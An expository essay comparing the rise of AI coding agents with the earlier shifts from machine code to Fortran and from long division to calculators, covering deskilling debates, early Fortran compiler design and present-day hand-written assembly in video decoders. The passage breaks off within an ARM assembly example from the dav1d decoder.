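# Will hand-written code go the way of assembly language and long division?

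## What the comparison claims and the terms it uses

Since the 1940s, people have written computer programs in very different notations. A computer's processor executes only machine code, which is instructions in the form of numbers. Few programmers alive today have written any. Most write in a high-level language such as Python, C or Fortran, in which one statement stands for many machine instructions, and rely on other programs, such as compilers, to produce the machine code. Lately a growing share of programmers have stopped writing high-level code as well. They describe what they want in ordinary language to a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and revises the code. Many of them, and many people at the companies that sell the agents, expect writing code by hand to become rare, as programming in assembly language did because of compilers and as long division did in most people's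 daily lives because of pocket calculators.

### One formula at several levels

The number of real solutions of the equation ax² + bx + c = 0 depends on the sign of d = b² − 4ac. In C, a high-level language from the early 1970s, a programmer can write that formula almost as it stands:

```
d = b*b - 4*a*c;
```

Beneath C lies assembly language, a notation that names individual machine instructions in words and symbols, nearly one for one. Take the kind of ARM processor found in most phones, and suppose that a, b and c already sit in the storage slots x0, x1 and x2. A programmer could then write:

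```
mul  x3, x1, x1    // x3 = b × b
mul  x4, x0, x2    // x4 = a × c
lsl  x4, x4, #2    // shift two binary places left: x4 = 4 × a × c
sub  x0, x3, x4    // x0 = b × b − 4 × a × c
```

In machine code the last of those lines is 11001011 00000100 00000000 01100000.

An assembly programmer has to choose the order of the four instructions, decide which slot holds what, and know that a shift can replace a multiplication by four. A good one would also notice that this processor can do the shift as part of the subtraction, which saves an instruction. A compiler takes over all of these decisions. It is a program that translates a high-level language into machine code according to the language's defined meaning, so the translation of any given line is either right or wrong. Compilers are also usually deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output every time.

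C is therefore a layer of abstraction, a level of description that lets people work without attending to the level beneath it. But the lower level can still affect the result. In algebra b can be as large as anyone likes, but a slot in this processor holds 64 binary digits, and b × b no longer fits once b passes about three billion. The program's result then differs from the formula's, and a programmer who has never heard of the slots will have trouble seeing why.

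A coding agent adds another level on top. The programmer asks for a function that reports how many real solutions the equation has, and the agent returns the line of C with the code around it. The request is a rough specification, a statement of what a program must do rather than how. It leaves open what should happen when a is zero and the equation is no longer quadratic. The agent's code will handle that case in some way, but may handle it differently if the programmer makes the same request again. People who argue about the comparison disagree most about whether this step is the same kind of thing as the compiler's.

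### The comparison at its strongest

Each time engineers added a new layer, experienced programmers distrusted it, believing no machine could match a person who knew the lower layer well. For a while they were right. Then the machine improved, the hours it saved outweighed its faults, and people stopped checking its output. Fortran went through all of this within a few years in the 1950s. The next generation never learned the lower layer and built larger things than their teachers had. A few specialists and enthusiasts keep the old skill alive, and nobody else misses it. Arithmetic by hand declined in the same way once calculators were cheap. English is now the top layer, today's doubts about AI code are the same ones programmers had about compilers, and in ten years a person who writes Python by hand will seem much like an assembly programmer does now.

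The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly tells a similar history. The first programmers wired circuits, and their successors flipped switches to enter binary code. Then came assembly language, Fortran and COBOL, C, and interpreted languages such as BASIC, which people at first considered a toy. Operating systems later spared most programmers from writing the code that drives a printer or a disk. At every stage, in O'Reilly's phrase, old skills became "still useful but no longer essential". He adds that the number of programmers grew each time because cheaper software found more buyers, a point that shorter versions of the history usually omit. He expects the number to grow again, but this is a prediction about jobs, and it could come true even if none of the new programmers could write a loop.

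During 2026, well-known engineers announced that the change had already happened. On 19 January Ryan Dahl, who created Node.js, a system on which much of the web's software runs, posted that "the era of humans writing code is over". He added that software engineers still had work to do, but that it was not writing syntax directly. Kevin van Zonneveld (2026) reprinted the post in *Stages of grief in AI development*. He recalled that hearing Dahl launch Node in 2009 had felt like a beginning, and wrote that this felt like an ending. Ten days after Dahl's post, the journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that leading engineers at the two companies no longer wrote any of their own code. In September David Fowler, a senior Microsoft engineer, said "Typing code is absolutely over". TechSpot's *Microsoft engineer says 'typing code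 is absolutely over'* (2026) interprets this as a remark about typing, not about the need for engineers.

At the end of November, Charles Lamanna, who heads Microsoft's Copilot products, made a much larger claim than Dahl and Fowler, who announced the end of writing code but not of reading it. According to *手搓代码时代已结束* (2026) ("The age of hand-rolled code is over"), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, he said that the time of both reading and writing code line by line has passed, and likened the change to the one from assembly to high-level languages. He still considers software architecture essential, according to TecStudio's *Chefe do Copilot diz que linguagem natural pode substituir linhas de código* (2026).

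### How much code AI writes at the end of 2026

The laboratories that build coding agents also use them heavily, and their figures for how much code AI writes have changed quickly. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI wrote 25% of the company's code. *Rethinking Programming Skills in the Age of Generative AI*, a 2026 conference paper by Bolici, Crowston and colleagues, still cites that figure as a sign of how widespread the tools are. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later the AI safety group Redwood Research, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, doubted that this was true even at Anthropic.

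It was roughly true there within another year. According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more. The two figures are compatible because the higher one also counts scripts and experimental code, and some of the merged lines that Claude didn't write were auto-generated rather than typed by a person.

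Lines of code are a poor measure of work, however. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some reasons, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, are that AI code may be more than twice as long as human code for the same function, and that some of it is low-stakes code nobody would have bothered to write before. A stricter count gives a much lower number. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index of research and development work led by Claude stood at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Work counts as led by Claude if Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision.

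OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) also estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks delegated by its researchers without human intervention. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The rate also varied widely by kind of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to its users. A companion OpenAI report, also titled *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. So a researcher at OpenAI may type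 almost no code and still spend much of the day steering agents.

The share looks much smaller outside the laboratories. On GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store their work, each saved set of changes is called a commit. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, accounted for 4.5% of public commits there in mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That figure excludes other companies' agents and commits to private company code.

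### What "deskilling" means

People who worry about these numbers often say that AI will deskill programmers. Deskilling is a fall in the skill that a job demands or that its workers have, usually because a machine has taken over part of the work. The idea owes most to *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith. Braverman argued that managers under capitalism separate the planning of work from its execution. They collect the craftsman's knowledge in an office, cut the craft into simple steps, and hire lower-paid people to carry out the steps, often with the help of machines. One of his main examples was the machine tool that runs from a punched tape. Machinists had read the drawing and decided how to cut the metal themselves. With the tape, a programmer in the office made those decisions, and someone with far less training could load the tape and watch the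 machine. "Deskilling" became the usual label in the long debate that followed. Critics objected that Braverman took the all-round craftsman as his standard and gave too little weight to the new skilled jobs that the same machines created, such as programming the tapes.

The word covers four things that can happen separately. A skill can become unnecessary because a machine does the job well enough that the work no longer suffers when nobody has the skill. This is a change in the work, and the people who have the skill may be as good as ever. A worker can lose an ability through lack of practice, which is skill loss. A newcomer can fail to acquire an ability because a tool did the work that would have taught it, which is a skill never formed. And employers can downgrade an occupation by paying less for it, asking for less training and allowing less discretion, whatever its members are able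 to do.

The cotton mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, show that an occupation can lose status even when it takes as long to learn as before. O'Reilly takes the case from the economic historian James Bessen, who compared the wage records of mill hands with those of the home-based craft workers they replaced in the early 1800s. The new "unskilled" hands took about as long to reach full pay as a craft apprentice had taken to earn a journeyman's wage. They were skilled workers with different skills. Yet wages in the industry stayed flat or fell for most of fifty years.

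Assembly language is usually described as a skill that became unnecessary for most programmers, so later programmers never learned it. Hardly anyone lost the skill, because hardly anyone now working ever had it. A senior engineer who hands everything to an agent, by contrast, may lose coding skills they already have. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months by the spring of 2026. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That may be skill loss, or it may only be the ordinary confusion of someone who did not write the system in question. Telling the two apart would require measuring unassisted performance, which is how well a person does the task without the tool. Output with the tool is little evidence of this, because a programmer's output can rise while their ability declines.

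### The parts of programming skill

Programming also involves several skills, and agents may not affect them all equally. In 1976 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman distinguished four, which Bolici and colleagues also use in their paper: reading, or understanding existing code (he called it comprehension); composing, or analysing a problem and writing a solution; debugging, or finding and correcting errors; and modifying, or adapting an existing program. When Dahl and Fowler say that writing code is over, they mean composing, and perhaps the typing part of modifying. The usual prediction is that people will be left with reading code. Anthropic expects that once AI code matches human code in quality, people will stop writing code entirely and only review it, and it says human review has already become a bottleneck at the company.

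Programmers use AI for more than writing code. When Anthropic surveyed its own engineers and researchers, the most common uses of Claude were debugging (fixing errors) and comprehension (learning about the codebase). The company also has an automated reviewer read every proposed change.

The other complication is whether a person can learn to read code well without having written much. Bolici and colleagues say that interpreting code is "typically thought to depend on code writing skills", and conclude that beginners who let an AI write their code will be unable to judge it. But the two studies they cite for this, from 1984 and 2008, seem to suggest the opposite, going by their own earlier summary. In the first, students could understand pieces of code that they could not have produced, and the second found that reading is a prerequisite for writing. If so, a person might in principle become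 a competent reviewer without becoming a fluent author. People who have written a lot of code may still review it better, and the same paper notes that experienced programmers are better at evaluating what an AI produces. But their experience includes years of reading and debugging as well as writing, and the answer depends heavily on which of these taught them to review.

### Three questions for every case

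Compilers, calculators, autopilots and the rest all took over part of somebody's skill, with very different results. Those results depended on how reliable the machine was, who still needed the old skill, and who kept it. If the machine almost never made mistakes, the skill could disappear without much harm. If it made occasional mistakes, somebody had to notice them, and often only a person with the old skill could. In the popular version of the comparison, nobody needs the skill once most people can do without it. But O'Reilly's own account leaves a few programmers to write the compilers that all the others depend on, and he exempts programmers of embedded systems, the small computers inside other devices, from his forecast of obsolescence. Hobbyists keep a skill for pleasure, employers pay specialists to keep it, schools teach it on principle, and regulators can require people to practise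 it. If a skill is still needed and none of these groups keeps it, people tend to find out only when the machine fails.

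## Fortran and the programmers who wrote machine code, 1954 to 1958

The case people cite most often is the compiler, and Fortran (short for "formula translating") was the one that won programmers over. IBM released it for its 704 computer in April 1957. John Backus, a programmer at IBM, proposed the project in late 1953, led the small group that built it and later wrote about it several times. Most of the evidence about Fortran's first years therefore comes from the people who built it. Backus did check his memory against the documents. For years he had said that his group took the idea of writing programs as algebra from a system at MIT. Backus (1981) withdrew that story in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* after rereading one of his own letters from 1954, which showed that the group had reached the idea independently.

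### Programming before Fortran

Early programmers had very little to work with. IBM's Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator, which ran from about 1948 to 1952, could store 150 numbers and read everything else, including its instructions, from punched tape. To repeat a set of instructions, operators glued the ends of the tape into a loop. In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus describes a calculation on this machine in which an error appeared and disappeared at regular intervals. Someone eventually found that the tape had a half twist, which made it a Möbius strip, so the machine read each number backwards on every second turn.

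Later machines were less odd but still awkward. Many had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, which represents very large and very small numbers by storing a number's digits separately from the position of its point. Without them, programmers had to work out in advance how large each quantity might grow and scale it to fit. Some machines kept their programs on a rotating drum. In *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over* (2003), the historian Nathan Ensmenger describes how programmers placed an instruction at the spot that would pass under the reading head when the machine needed it.

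Programmers learned such tricks mostly by themselves. The one general technique in wide use was the subroutine, a piece of code that other programs can call. Backus, who called programming in those years "a black art", recalls that nobody could read existing programs well enough to adapt them, so programmers had to start from scratch on each new problem.

People who had mastered machine code were proud of it, and many, in Backus's words, "began to regard themselves as members of a priesthood". Backus had spent the 1950s arguing with these programmers, and he published that description a quarter of a century later. The programmers welcomed simple tools that took over clerical work, such as assemblers, which turn assembly language into machine code, but they laughed at plans to open programming to a larger public. At a symposium on automatic programming in May 1954, two speakers reported that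 many professional users objected even to letting people enter numbers in decimal.

### Why they doubted automatic programming

Some of the resistance was snobbery, but the doubters also had good evidence. "Automatic programming" then meant almost any tool that did part of the programmer's work. The most popular kind imitated a more convenient computer with floating-point arithmetic and easier instructions. The user wrote for the imaginary machine, and a program on the real machine read those instructions one at a time and carried them out. Backus himself had written such a system, Speedcoding, for the IBM 701. According to Backus, all the early systems slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten, a serious drawback when computer time was so expensive.

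Some of their promoters made things worse by giving talks that credited the systems with "almost human abilities" to understand what the user wanted. The systems turned out to do clerical tasks, with many exceptions, and were slow and hard to use. Programmers who had heard a few of these talks became skeptical of later ones.

By January 1954 J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had a good compiler running at MIT that accepted algebraic formulas. It got fewer than three pages in a 28-page paper on MIT's programming systems, and Backus found hardly any mention of it in print for years afterwards. He blamed the snobbery of the programming priesthood. But the compiler's programs also ran about ten times slower than hand-coded ones, which alone would have put off most people with real work to do. They were slow partly because Laning and Zierler had begun the compiler when MIT's computer had only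 1,024 storage locations.

The reason for trying again was money. By Backus's account, the programmers at a typical computer centre cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging took a quarter to a half of the machine's time. Programming and debugging could make up three quarters of the cost of running a computer, and the share would rise as computers got cheaper. Backus also gave "an unusually lazy nature" as a reason for his interest in making programming easier.

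### "Nowhere to hide"

The IBM 704 had circuits for floating-point arithmetic, which made that arithmetic about ten times faster. It also had three index registers, small stores whose contents the machine combines with the address in an instruction so that one instruction can work through a long list of numbers. Both features made the 704 much easier to program by hand, but they also made it much harder to write a good compiler for it.

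Backus said that fast arithmetic left inefficiencies "nowhere to hide", and a calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that one step of a program needs 100 units of time for arithmetic and 10 for housekeeping, such as finding the next number and counting the steps. An inefficient compiler that triples the housekeeping raises the total from 110 units to 130, and few users would complain. If the arithmetic becomes ten times faster, the hand-coded step takes 20 units and the compiled step takes 40, so the same compiler halves the program's speed.

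John Backus's group believed that if Fortran, in its first months, turned an ordinary scientific program into one that ran only half as fast as a hand-coded version, "acceptance of our system would be in serious danger". So they made up the language as they went along, considering its design the easy part, and spent most of their effort on the translator.

In late 1954 and early 1955 Backus and two colleagues, Harlan Herrick and Irving Ziller, gave five or six talks to customers who had ordered a 704. Most listeners did not believe that a compiler could produce efficient programs, and they offered almost no suggestions. They were wrong about efficiency, but the group's other forecasts deserved some doubt. The group had promised in its first report on the language that Fortran would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". It also told customers that the compiler would be ready in about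 six months, and it kept giving that estimate for more than two years. One of the talks led United Aircraft to lend the project Roy Nutt, an expert on assembly programs and on getting data in and out of computers.

### Inside the compiler

A Fortran statement looked much like the formula it stood for. This one, from Backus, Beeber and colleagues, in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (1957), finds one solution of the equation ax² + bx + c = 0:

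```
ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A
```

SQRTF takes a square root, and two asterisks mean "to the power of". The compiler turned a program of such statements into machine code in six stages, which the group called sections. One to three people were responsible for each section and invented most of its methods.

Section 1 read the program once, from start to finish, and translated the arithmetic. It gave each operation in a formula a level, so that multiplication came before addition and anything in brackets came first. Then it removed unnecessary steps. In the formula above, it would calculate B/2.0 once, although the programmer wrote it twice, and square it with a single multiplication. If the programmer had written 2.01 in place of the exponent 2, the program would have needed a slower, general routine for powers.

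Section 2, by Robert Nelson and Ziller, handled loops. The following lines add up the third row of a table, A, that has 20 rows and 20 columns:

```
      S = 0.0
      DO 5 J = 1, 20
    5 S = S + A(3,J)
```

The DO statement repeats everything down to statement 5, first with J equal to 1, then 2, and so on up to 20. Fortran stored tables column by column, so neighbouring numbers in a row lie 20 places apart in memory. The obvious way to find A(3,J) is to multiply J − 1 by 20 and add 3 at every step. A good assembly programmer would avoid the multiplication by moving 20 places on from the previous number. Section 2 produced the same shortcut, but to do so safely it had to check that only the DO statement was changing J.

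The compiler also moved calculations out of a loop when their result was the same every time round, so the machine did them once instead of thousands of times. When two nested loops amounted to a straight run through memory, it replaced them with a single loop. But these methods applied only to loops that the programmer wrote with DO, and loops built from separate tests and jumps were less efficient. The number of cases to analyse also grew exponentially with the number of subscripts (the I and J in A(I,J)), which is a main reason Fortran allowed no more than three.

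The next difficulty was that the 704 had only three index registers, while a program with several tables and loops might make good use of a dozen. Nelson and Ziller at first meant to choose the registers themselves, but soon found that they could not do it well. Backus then suggested that they write for an imaginary 704 with unlimited index registers and leave later sections to fit the result to the real machine. Section 3, by Richard Goldberg, merged the output of the first two sections into one program for this imaginary computer.

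Section 4, by Lois Haibt, estimated which parts of that program would run most often. It divided the program into basic blocks, stretches of code that the machine can enter only at the top and leave only at the bottom. Then it simulated a run, using random numbers to choose a path at each branch. A programmer who knew that one branch was much more likely than another could say so in a FREQUENCY statement.

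Section 5, which Sheldon Best wrote while on loan from MIT, used those estimates to fit everything into three registers. It began with the busiest path through the program and worked outwards. When it needed a register and all three were in use, it searched ahead through the program for the one it could give up with the least extra work. As a result, the program saved and reloaded registers mostly on paths it seldom took. Backus notes that for code without branches, Best's rule was the same as one that Belady proved optimal in 1965. Section 6, by Nutt, assembled the finished instructions into binary code and added any library routines the program needed.

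The translator had about 24,000 instructions, and 14,000 of them were in the three sections that dealt with loops and index registers (2, 4 and 5). So most of the work went into the kind of housekeeping that experienced programmers thought only a person could do well. Backus and his colleagues were expert assembly programmers themselves, yet they were "often astonished" by the first fragments of compiled programs, which appeared in 1956. Some jumps matched no jump in the Fortran. The same DO statement might produce no instructions in one program and several scattered groups in another. But whoever had written the relevant section of the translator could always explain the result.

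Fortran had to compete with hand-coded programs from the day it came out. The usual history, in which automatic programming gradually won over sceptics, fits the field as a whole, whose early systems were slow, but not Fortran. Compilers also did not improve steadily after it. Backus writes that no other compiler handled loops as well as Fortran's until the middle and late 1960s, and that the first Fortran IV compiler produced worse code than Fortran II had.

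### The evidence that it worked

In their 1957 paper, Backus and colleagues described one job in which a programmer took a one-day course in Fortran, studied the manual, and then wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The 704 took six minutes to translate it into about 1,000 machine instructions. The first run gave wrong results. The programmer traced the error to one Fortran statement by studying the output, without inspecting the machine's memory, and the corrected program worked. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging, and that the result would not have run appreciably faster. As far as the paper shows, nobody wrote a hand-coded version to check. The group warned that a single case seldom gives a good measure of a system, particularly when the people who built the system choose it.

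The example also had an unusually high ratio of instructions to statements. Its 47 statements produced 1,000 instructions, or about 21 per statement. A year later, in *Automatic Programming* (1958), Backus gave an average of 7, not counting subroutines, which would make about 330 instructions from 47 statements. The library may explain the difference, since the 1957 paper does not specify whether the 1,000 instructions include routines such as the square root. If they do, two thirds of them may be code that an assembly programmer would also have taken from a library. If they do not, the job was exceptionally well suited to Fortran, because the paper's range for its first programs, also without library routines, was about 4 to 20 instructions per statement. Either way, the average of 7 is the better guide to what a typical user got.

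The 1958 report also had better evidence on cost. The Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract, kept careful records of programmers' time and the machine time used for debugging. With Fortran, its average cost per debugged instruction was about a quarter of what it was with assembly language. Programs for the same job were about equally long either way, so the saving on a whole program was about the same. When people programmed by hand, programming and debugging made up half to three quarters of the cost of solving a problem. Cutting that part to a quarter of its former level would lower the total cost by about 38% to 56%. The group had originally aimed to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what they had been, so the result fell a little short of the plan and far short of eliminating them.

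These are still IBM's figures about an IBM product. The bureau compared some jobs in assembly language with other jobs in Fortran, and its programmers may well have used Fortran for the jobs that suited it. Backus gave no measurements of running speed, and said only that users had found compiled programs ran about as fast as hand-coded ones. The best support for that statement is that customers used Fortran even though they paid for their own computer time and many of them had doubted the claim in 1955.

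Programmers who wrote machine code adopted Fortran quickly. In April 1958, a year after its release, a survey of 26 installations with an IBM 704 found that more than half used it for most of their problems. Many used it for 80% or more of their work, especially newer installations, which had fewer old programs and old habits. Later in 1958, about 60 installations could use Fortran, and Backus reported that it was producing more than half of the machine instructions written for their 66 machines. Like today's percentages of AI-written code, this share measures output, not work. If an instruction cost a quarter as much to produce with Fortran as by hand, then half of the instructions took about a fifth of the money spent on programming.

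### The ways back down

Fortran users still had access to low-level code. Backus and colleagues listed a tape of the program in assembly language as one of the translator's possible outputs. A programmer who disliked some part of the program could change the instructions and assemble the altered version. Each installation also received a complete listing of the compiler in symbolic form, four or five inches thick, which users called the "Tome".

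Most users had little reason to go that far. When a program went wrong they corrected the Fortran, as the programmer in the 1957 example did. The translator had plenty of errors at first, and the group that wrote it was responsible for fixing them. Until late in the summer of 1957, Hal Stern, a member of the group, collected reports of errors by telegram, letter and phone from all over the country, passed them to the people responsible, and sent correction cards to every installation. Each correction fixed the fault for every user, which is partly why people could eventually stop reading what a compiler produced.

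Fortran II, which came out in the spring of 1958, let programmers write their own subroutines and translate them separately. A program called a subroutine written in machine language the same way it called one written in Fortran. A team could therefore write by hand only the part that needed special treatment, such as an unusual routine for reading data, and leave the rest to the compiler.

Fortran III went furthest and let programmers put machine instructions between the lines of a Fortran program. Backus illustrated this with what he called a "not-very-good program", a subroutine that takes one 36-digit binary word from the 704's memory and records each digit as a separate number in a table. Fortran was built for arithmetic and had no convenient way to pick out single binary digits, so five machine instructions do that part, while Fortran runs the loop, assigns the storage and finds the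 right place in the table. Programmers who mix C with assembly language still divide the work in much this way. IBM never released Fortran III generally. About 20 installations, most of them IBM's own, used it from the winter of 1958–59 until the early 1960s. Because its programs could contain 704 instructions, it disappeared with the 704.

### Did compilers deskill programmers?

Fortran lowered the skill needed to get a program working. By 1957 people who had never programmed were learning it in courses of one to three days, and one of the project's goals had been to let engineers and scientists write their own programs. It is much harder to tell whether compilers also deskilled professional programmers. None of the figures from 1957 and 1958 measures how well Fortran users could still write machine code, so the argument has mostly been about the occupation rather than individual programmers'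 skills.

Philip Kraft, a sociologist at the State University of New York at Binghamton, took the gloomiest view in *Programmers and Managers* (1977). He interviewed programmers and their managers and applied Braverman's argument about machinists to them. He argued that managers had set out to break programming into simple, standard pieces so that fewer, lower-paid people could do it, and eventually machines. He thought most programmers already did little more than carry out work assigned by others. His main example was structured programming, which builds every program from a few standard patterns of sequence, choice and repetition. He also mentioned ready-made program parts, and locked computer rooms that kept programmers away from the machine. Compilers had a smaller role in his argument, although in a separate article he listed high-level languages among the developments that made it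 easier to turn programming into routine work.

Managers wanted something like this. *Software as Labor Process*, a historical survey of programming as a job by Ensmenger and Aspray, collects examples from the trade press. General Electric claimed that its G-WIZ compiler would let managers do their own programming. IBM advertised its language PL/I with a young woman called Susie Meyers, who supposedly needed no programming experience to write both business and scientific programs. But the two historians think that Kraft took such talk too literally, because the management literature he relied on described "imagined ideals more than current reality". As early as 1971, the sociologist Enid Mumford had singled out data processing as a field where people who wanted to simplify jobs had not got their way.

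The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra was much ruder in *A book review* (1978), complaining that the book contained almost no evidence from which readers could draw their own conclusions. For example, Kraft had written, without proof, that managers routinely replaced experienced programmers with cheaper young ones. Dijkstra thought that the reverse of deskilling had happened. In his view, machines had taken over the clerical tedium and people had then found more ambitious uses for computers, so the profession as a whole needed more intellectual sophistication. Older programmers with little formal training might struggle, but because the work had become too hard for them. Dijkstra's evidence was not much better than Kraft's, however. It came largely from the managers he had met, and he admitted that he might never have met an average one. He was also a leading advocate of structured programming.

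Kraft's forecasts look poor in hindsight. Some three decades later, *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*, a column in Communications of the ACM, went through several of them. Kraft had expected programming to be increasingly split up and deskilled, but software had become more complex. He had expected managers to bring the maintenance of old programs under bureaucratic control, but they still had not. The column adds that structured programming had largely disappeared. That seems wrong to me, because its patterns became so normal that people stopped needing a name for them.

 

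The columnist disagrees with Kraft about compilers, arguing that a high-level language frees programmers from the details of the machine and lets them concentrate on the problem. Ensmenger reaches a similar conclusion from the history of the job, which did not begin as a craft. In the late 1940s Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann wrote what became the standard textbooks on programming. They divided the work between a planner, usually a scientist, and a coder, who merely turned the plan into instructions. On the ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, the coders were women, and their superiors regarded the work as clerical. But the coders often had to rework the mathematics, and they learned to diagnose faults in the machine. During the 1950s most companies gave up the distinction and called everyone a programmer.

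Fortran and the business language COBOL then took over much of the work that coders had been hired to do. The languages' sponsors had hoped to need fewer skilled programmers, but Ensmenger finds that the languages raised programmers' status by leaving them more time for analysis and design. Kraft saw a decline because he compared the programmers of the 1970s with the freewheeling experts of the 1950s, but their status was higher than that of the coders of the 1940s.

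Employers did not behave as if they could do without them. By 1967 the United States had at least 100,000 programmers, and industry observers thought that it needed 50,000 more at once. *Fortune* magazine called programming "probably the country's highest paid technological occupation". Some firms in New York even sent programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison, according to Ensmenger and Aspray. The official counts begin in 1970, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Information Technology Workers* gives them on a consistent basis:

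| Year | Computer workers in the US | Share of the civilian labour force |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 450,000 | 0.6% |
| 1980 | 781,000 | 0.8% |
| 1990 | 1.5 million | 1.2% |
| 2000 | 3.4 million | 2.5% |
| 2010 | 4.0 million | 2.5% |
| 2014 | 4.6 million | 2.9% |

These figures cover more than programmers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Occupations in Information Technology* shows that the original three job categories had become 12 by 2010, including web developers and support specialists. By contrast, the number of full-time employees classed as computer programmers fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 485,000 in 2007, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time*. Changes in job titles probably explain some of that fall. A reply to a reader under *How many programmers are there?* on Ensmenger's website points out that the bureau had added categories, such as software developer,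 that cover some of the same work.

The growth is evidence against the idea that managers were getting rid of programmers. It is weaker evidence that the work still required skill, because an employer who makes a job simpler may hire more people to do it. Better evidence of skill is that a compiler could take over only a little of the job. In 1965 Willis Ware, an experienced observer of the industry, estimated that at least half of the working hours in a programming project went into analysing and defining the problem, before anyone wrote any code.

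## Who still writes assembly language

Compilers now write most machine instructions, but some people still write them by hand, either for an employer or because they enjoy it. The usual source for their number is the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In the 2025 survey, about 7% of respondents had done extensive work in assembly language over the past year, against 66% for JavaScript. The survey also found that 6.9% wanted to use assembly next, including 45% of those who had already used it (Stack Overflow, 2025). Those existing users made up only about 3% of all respondents, so more than half of the people who wanted to write assembly had not done much of it lately. The leading languages barely changed places in 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

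The 7% is a share of survey respondents, not of the world's programmers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), which draws on the same survey, warns that respondents choose to take part and may not be representative. The question also counts an engineer who writes assembly every day the same as a student who spent a term on it, and students probably push the figure up. Stack Overflow's charts link the languages people have used with the ones they want to use next, but only if about a tenth of the group shares the link. Assembly appears in the chart for people learning to code but not in the one for professional developers.

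The share of computer workers who can write assembly has collapsed, but the number who can may have fallen much less. The United States had 4.6 million computer workers in 2014. If 2% of them write some assembly in a year, that makes about 90,000 people, nearly as many as the roughly 100,000 who worked as American programmers in 1967.

### Video decoders

In *How AI Raises the Bar for Developers*, published in Communications of the ACM, the engineer Siddhartha Rai argues that some programmers stayed at the lower level because their tasks were possible only there. That is literally true of parts of an operating system. Much of today's assembly is in video software, where a C program would produce the same picture but might produce it too late.

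The programmers of FFmpeg, a free software library that handles video in many players, browsers and websites, write their vector code by hand in assembly language. Vector instructions apply one operation to 16 or 32 numbers at once, and decoders, the programs that turn compressed video back into pictures, need them to keep up. High-definition video at 60 frames per second has about 124 million pixels per second, so a processor core running at 3 gigahertz has about 24 clock cycles for each pixel, and a pixel may need several rounds of arithmetic. According to the assembly lessons that FFmpeg publishes for newcomers, it is very common for hand-written vector code to run ten or more times faster than compiled code.

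VideoLAN, the group behind the VLC media player, worked with FFmpeg's programmers on dav1d, a decoder for the newer AV1 format. In 2021 dav1d contained about 140,000 lines of assembly, according to *dav1d 0.9.1* by Jean-Baptiste Kempf, who leads VideoLAN. It is that long partly because programmers must write each routine again for each family of processors. Kempf listed five versions, three for desktop computers and two for ARM chips. Many routines also need separate code for pictures with finer colour.

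Compilers can produce vector instructions on their own, a process called automatic vectorisation. *Autovectorization measurements from dav1d and ffmpeg*, a post on a forum for compiler developers, reports a test of this on an eight-core ARM server with all of dav1d's assembly switched off. Compiled with Clang, the remaining C code decoded 118 frames per second without vectorisation and 177 with it. GCC, another compiler, did slightly better. Vectorisation sped up decoding by 40–50%, but the C code was still far slower than the hand-written version.

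### One routine, from C to assembly

For many blocks of pixels, an AV1 file stores a direction and a correction. The decoder fills the block by extending the pixels around its edge in that direction, then adds the correction. One routine in the dav1d decoder handles the directions that need only the row of pixels above the block, including some past its right edge.

A line drawn from a pixel in that direction usually meets the row above at a point between two pixels, and the decoder has to blend them. AV1 measures the position in 64ths. Suppose that the two neighbours have brightness 100 and 140 and the line lands a quarter of the way from the first to the second, at 16/64. The blend is (100 × 48 + 140 × 16) / 64 = 110. In C, one row of the block looks roughly like this:

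```
for (x = 0; x < width; x++)
    out[x] = (above[i+x]*(64-f) + above[i+x+1]*f + 32) >> 6;
```

Here f is the position in 64ths, and adding 32 and shifting six binary places divides by 64 with rounding. Every pixel in the row has the same f, so an ARM processor can blend eight pixels with three instructions:

```
umull  v2.8h, v0.8b, v4.8b    // eight left neighbours × (64 − f)
umlal  v2.8h, v1.8b, v5.8b    // add eight right neighbours × f
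rshrn  v2.8b, v2.8h, #6       // round, divide by 64, pack into eight bytes
```

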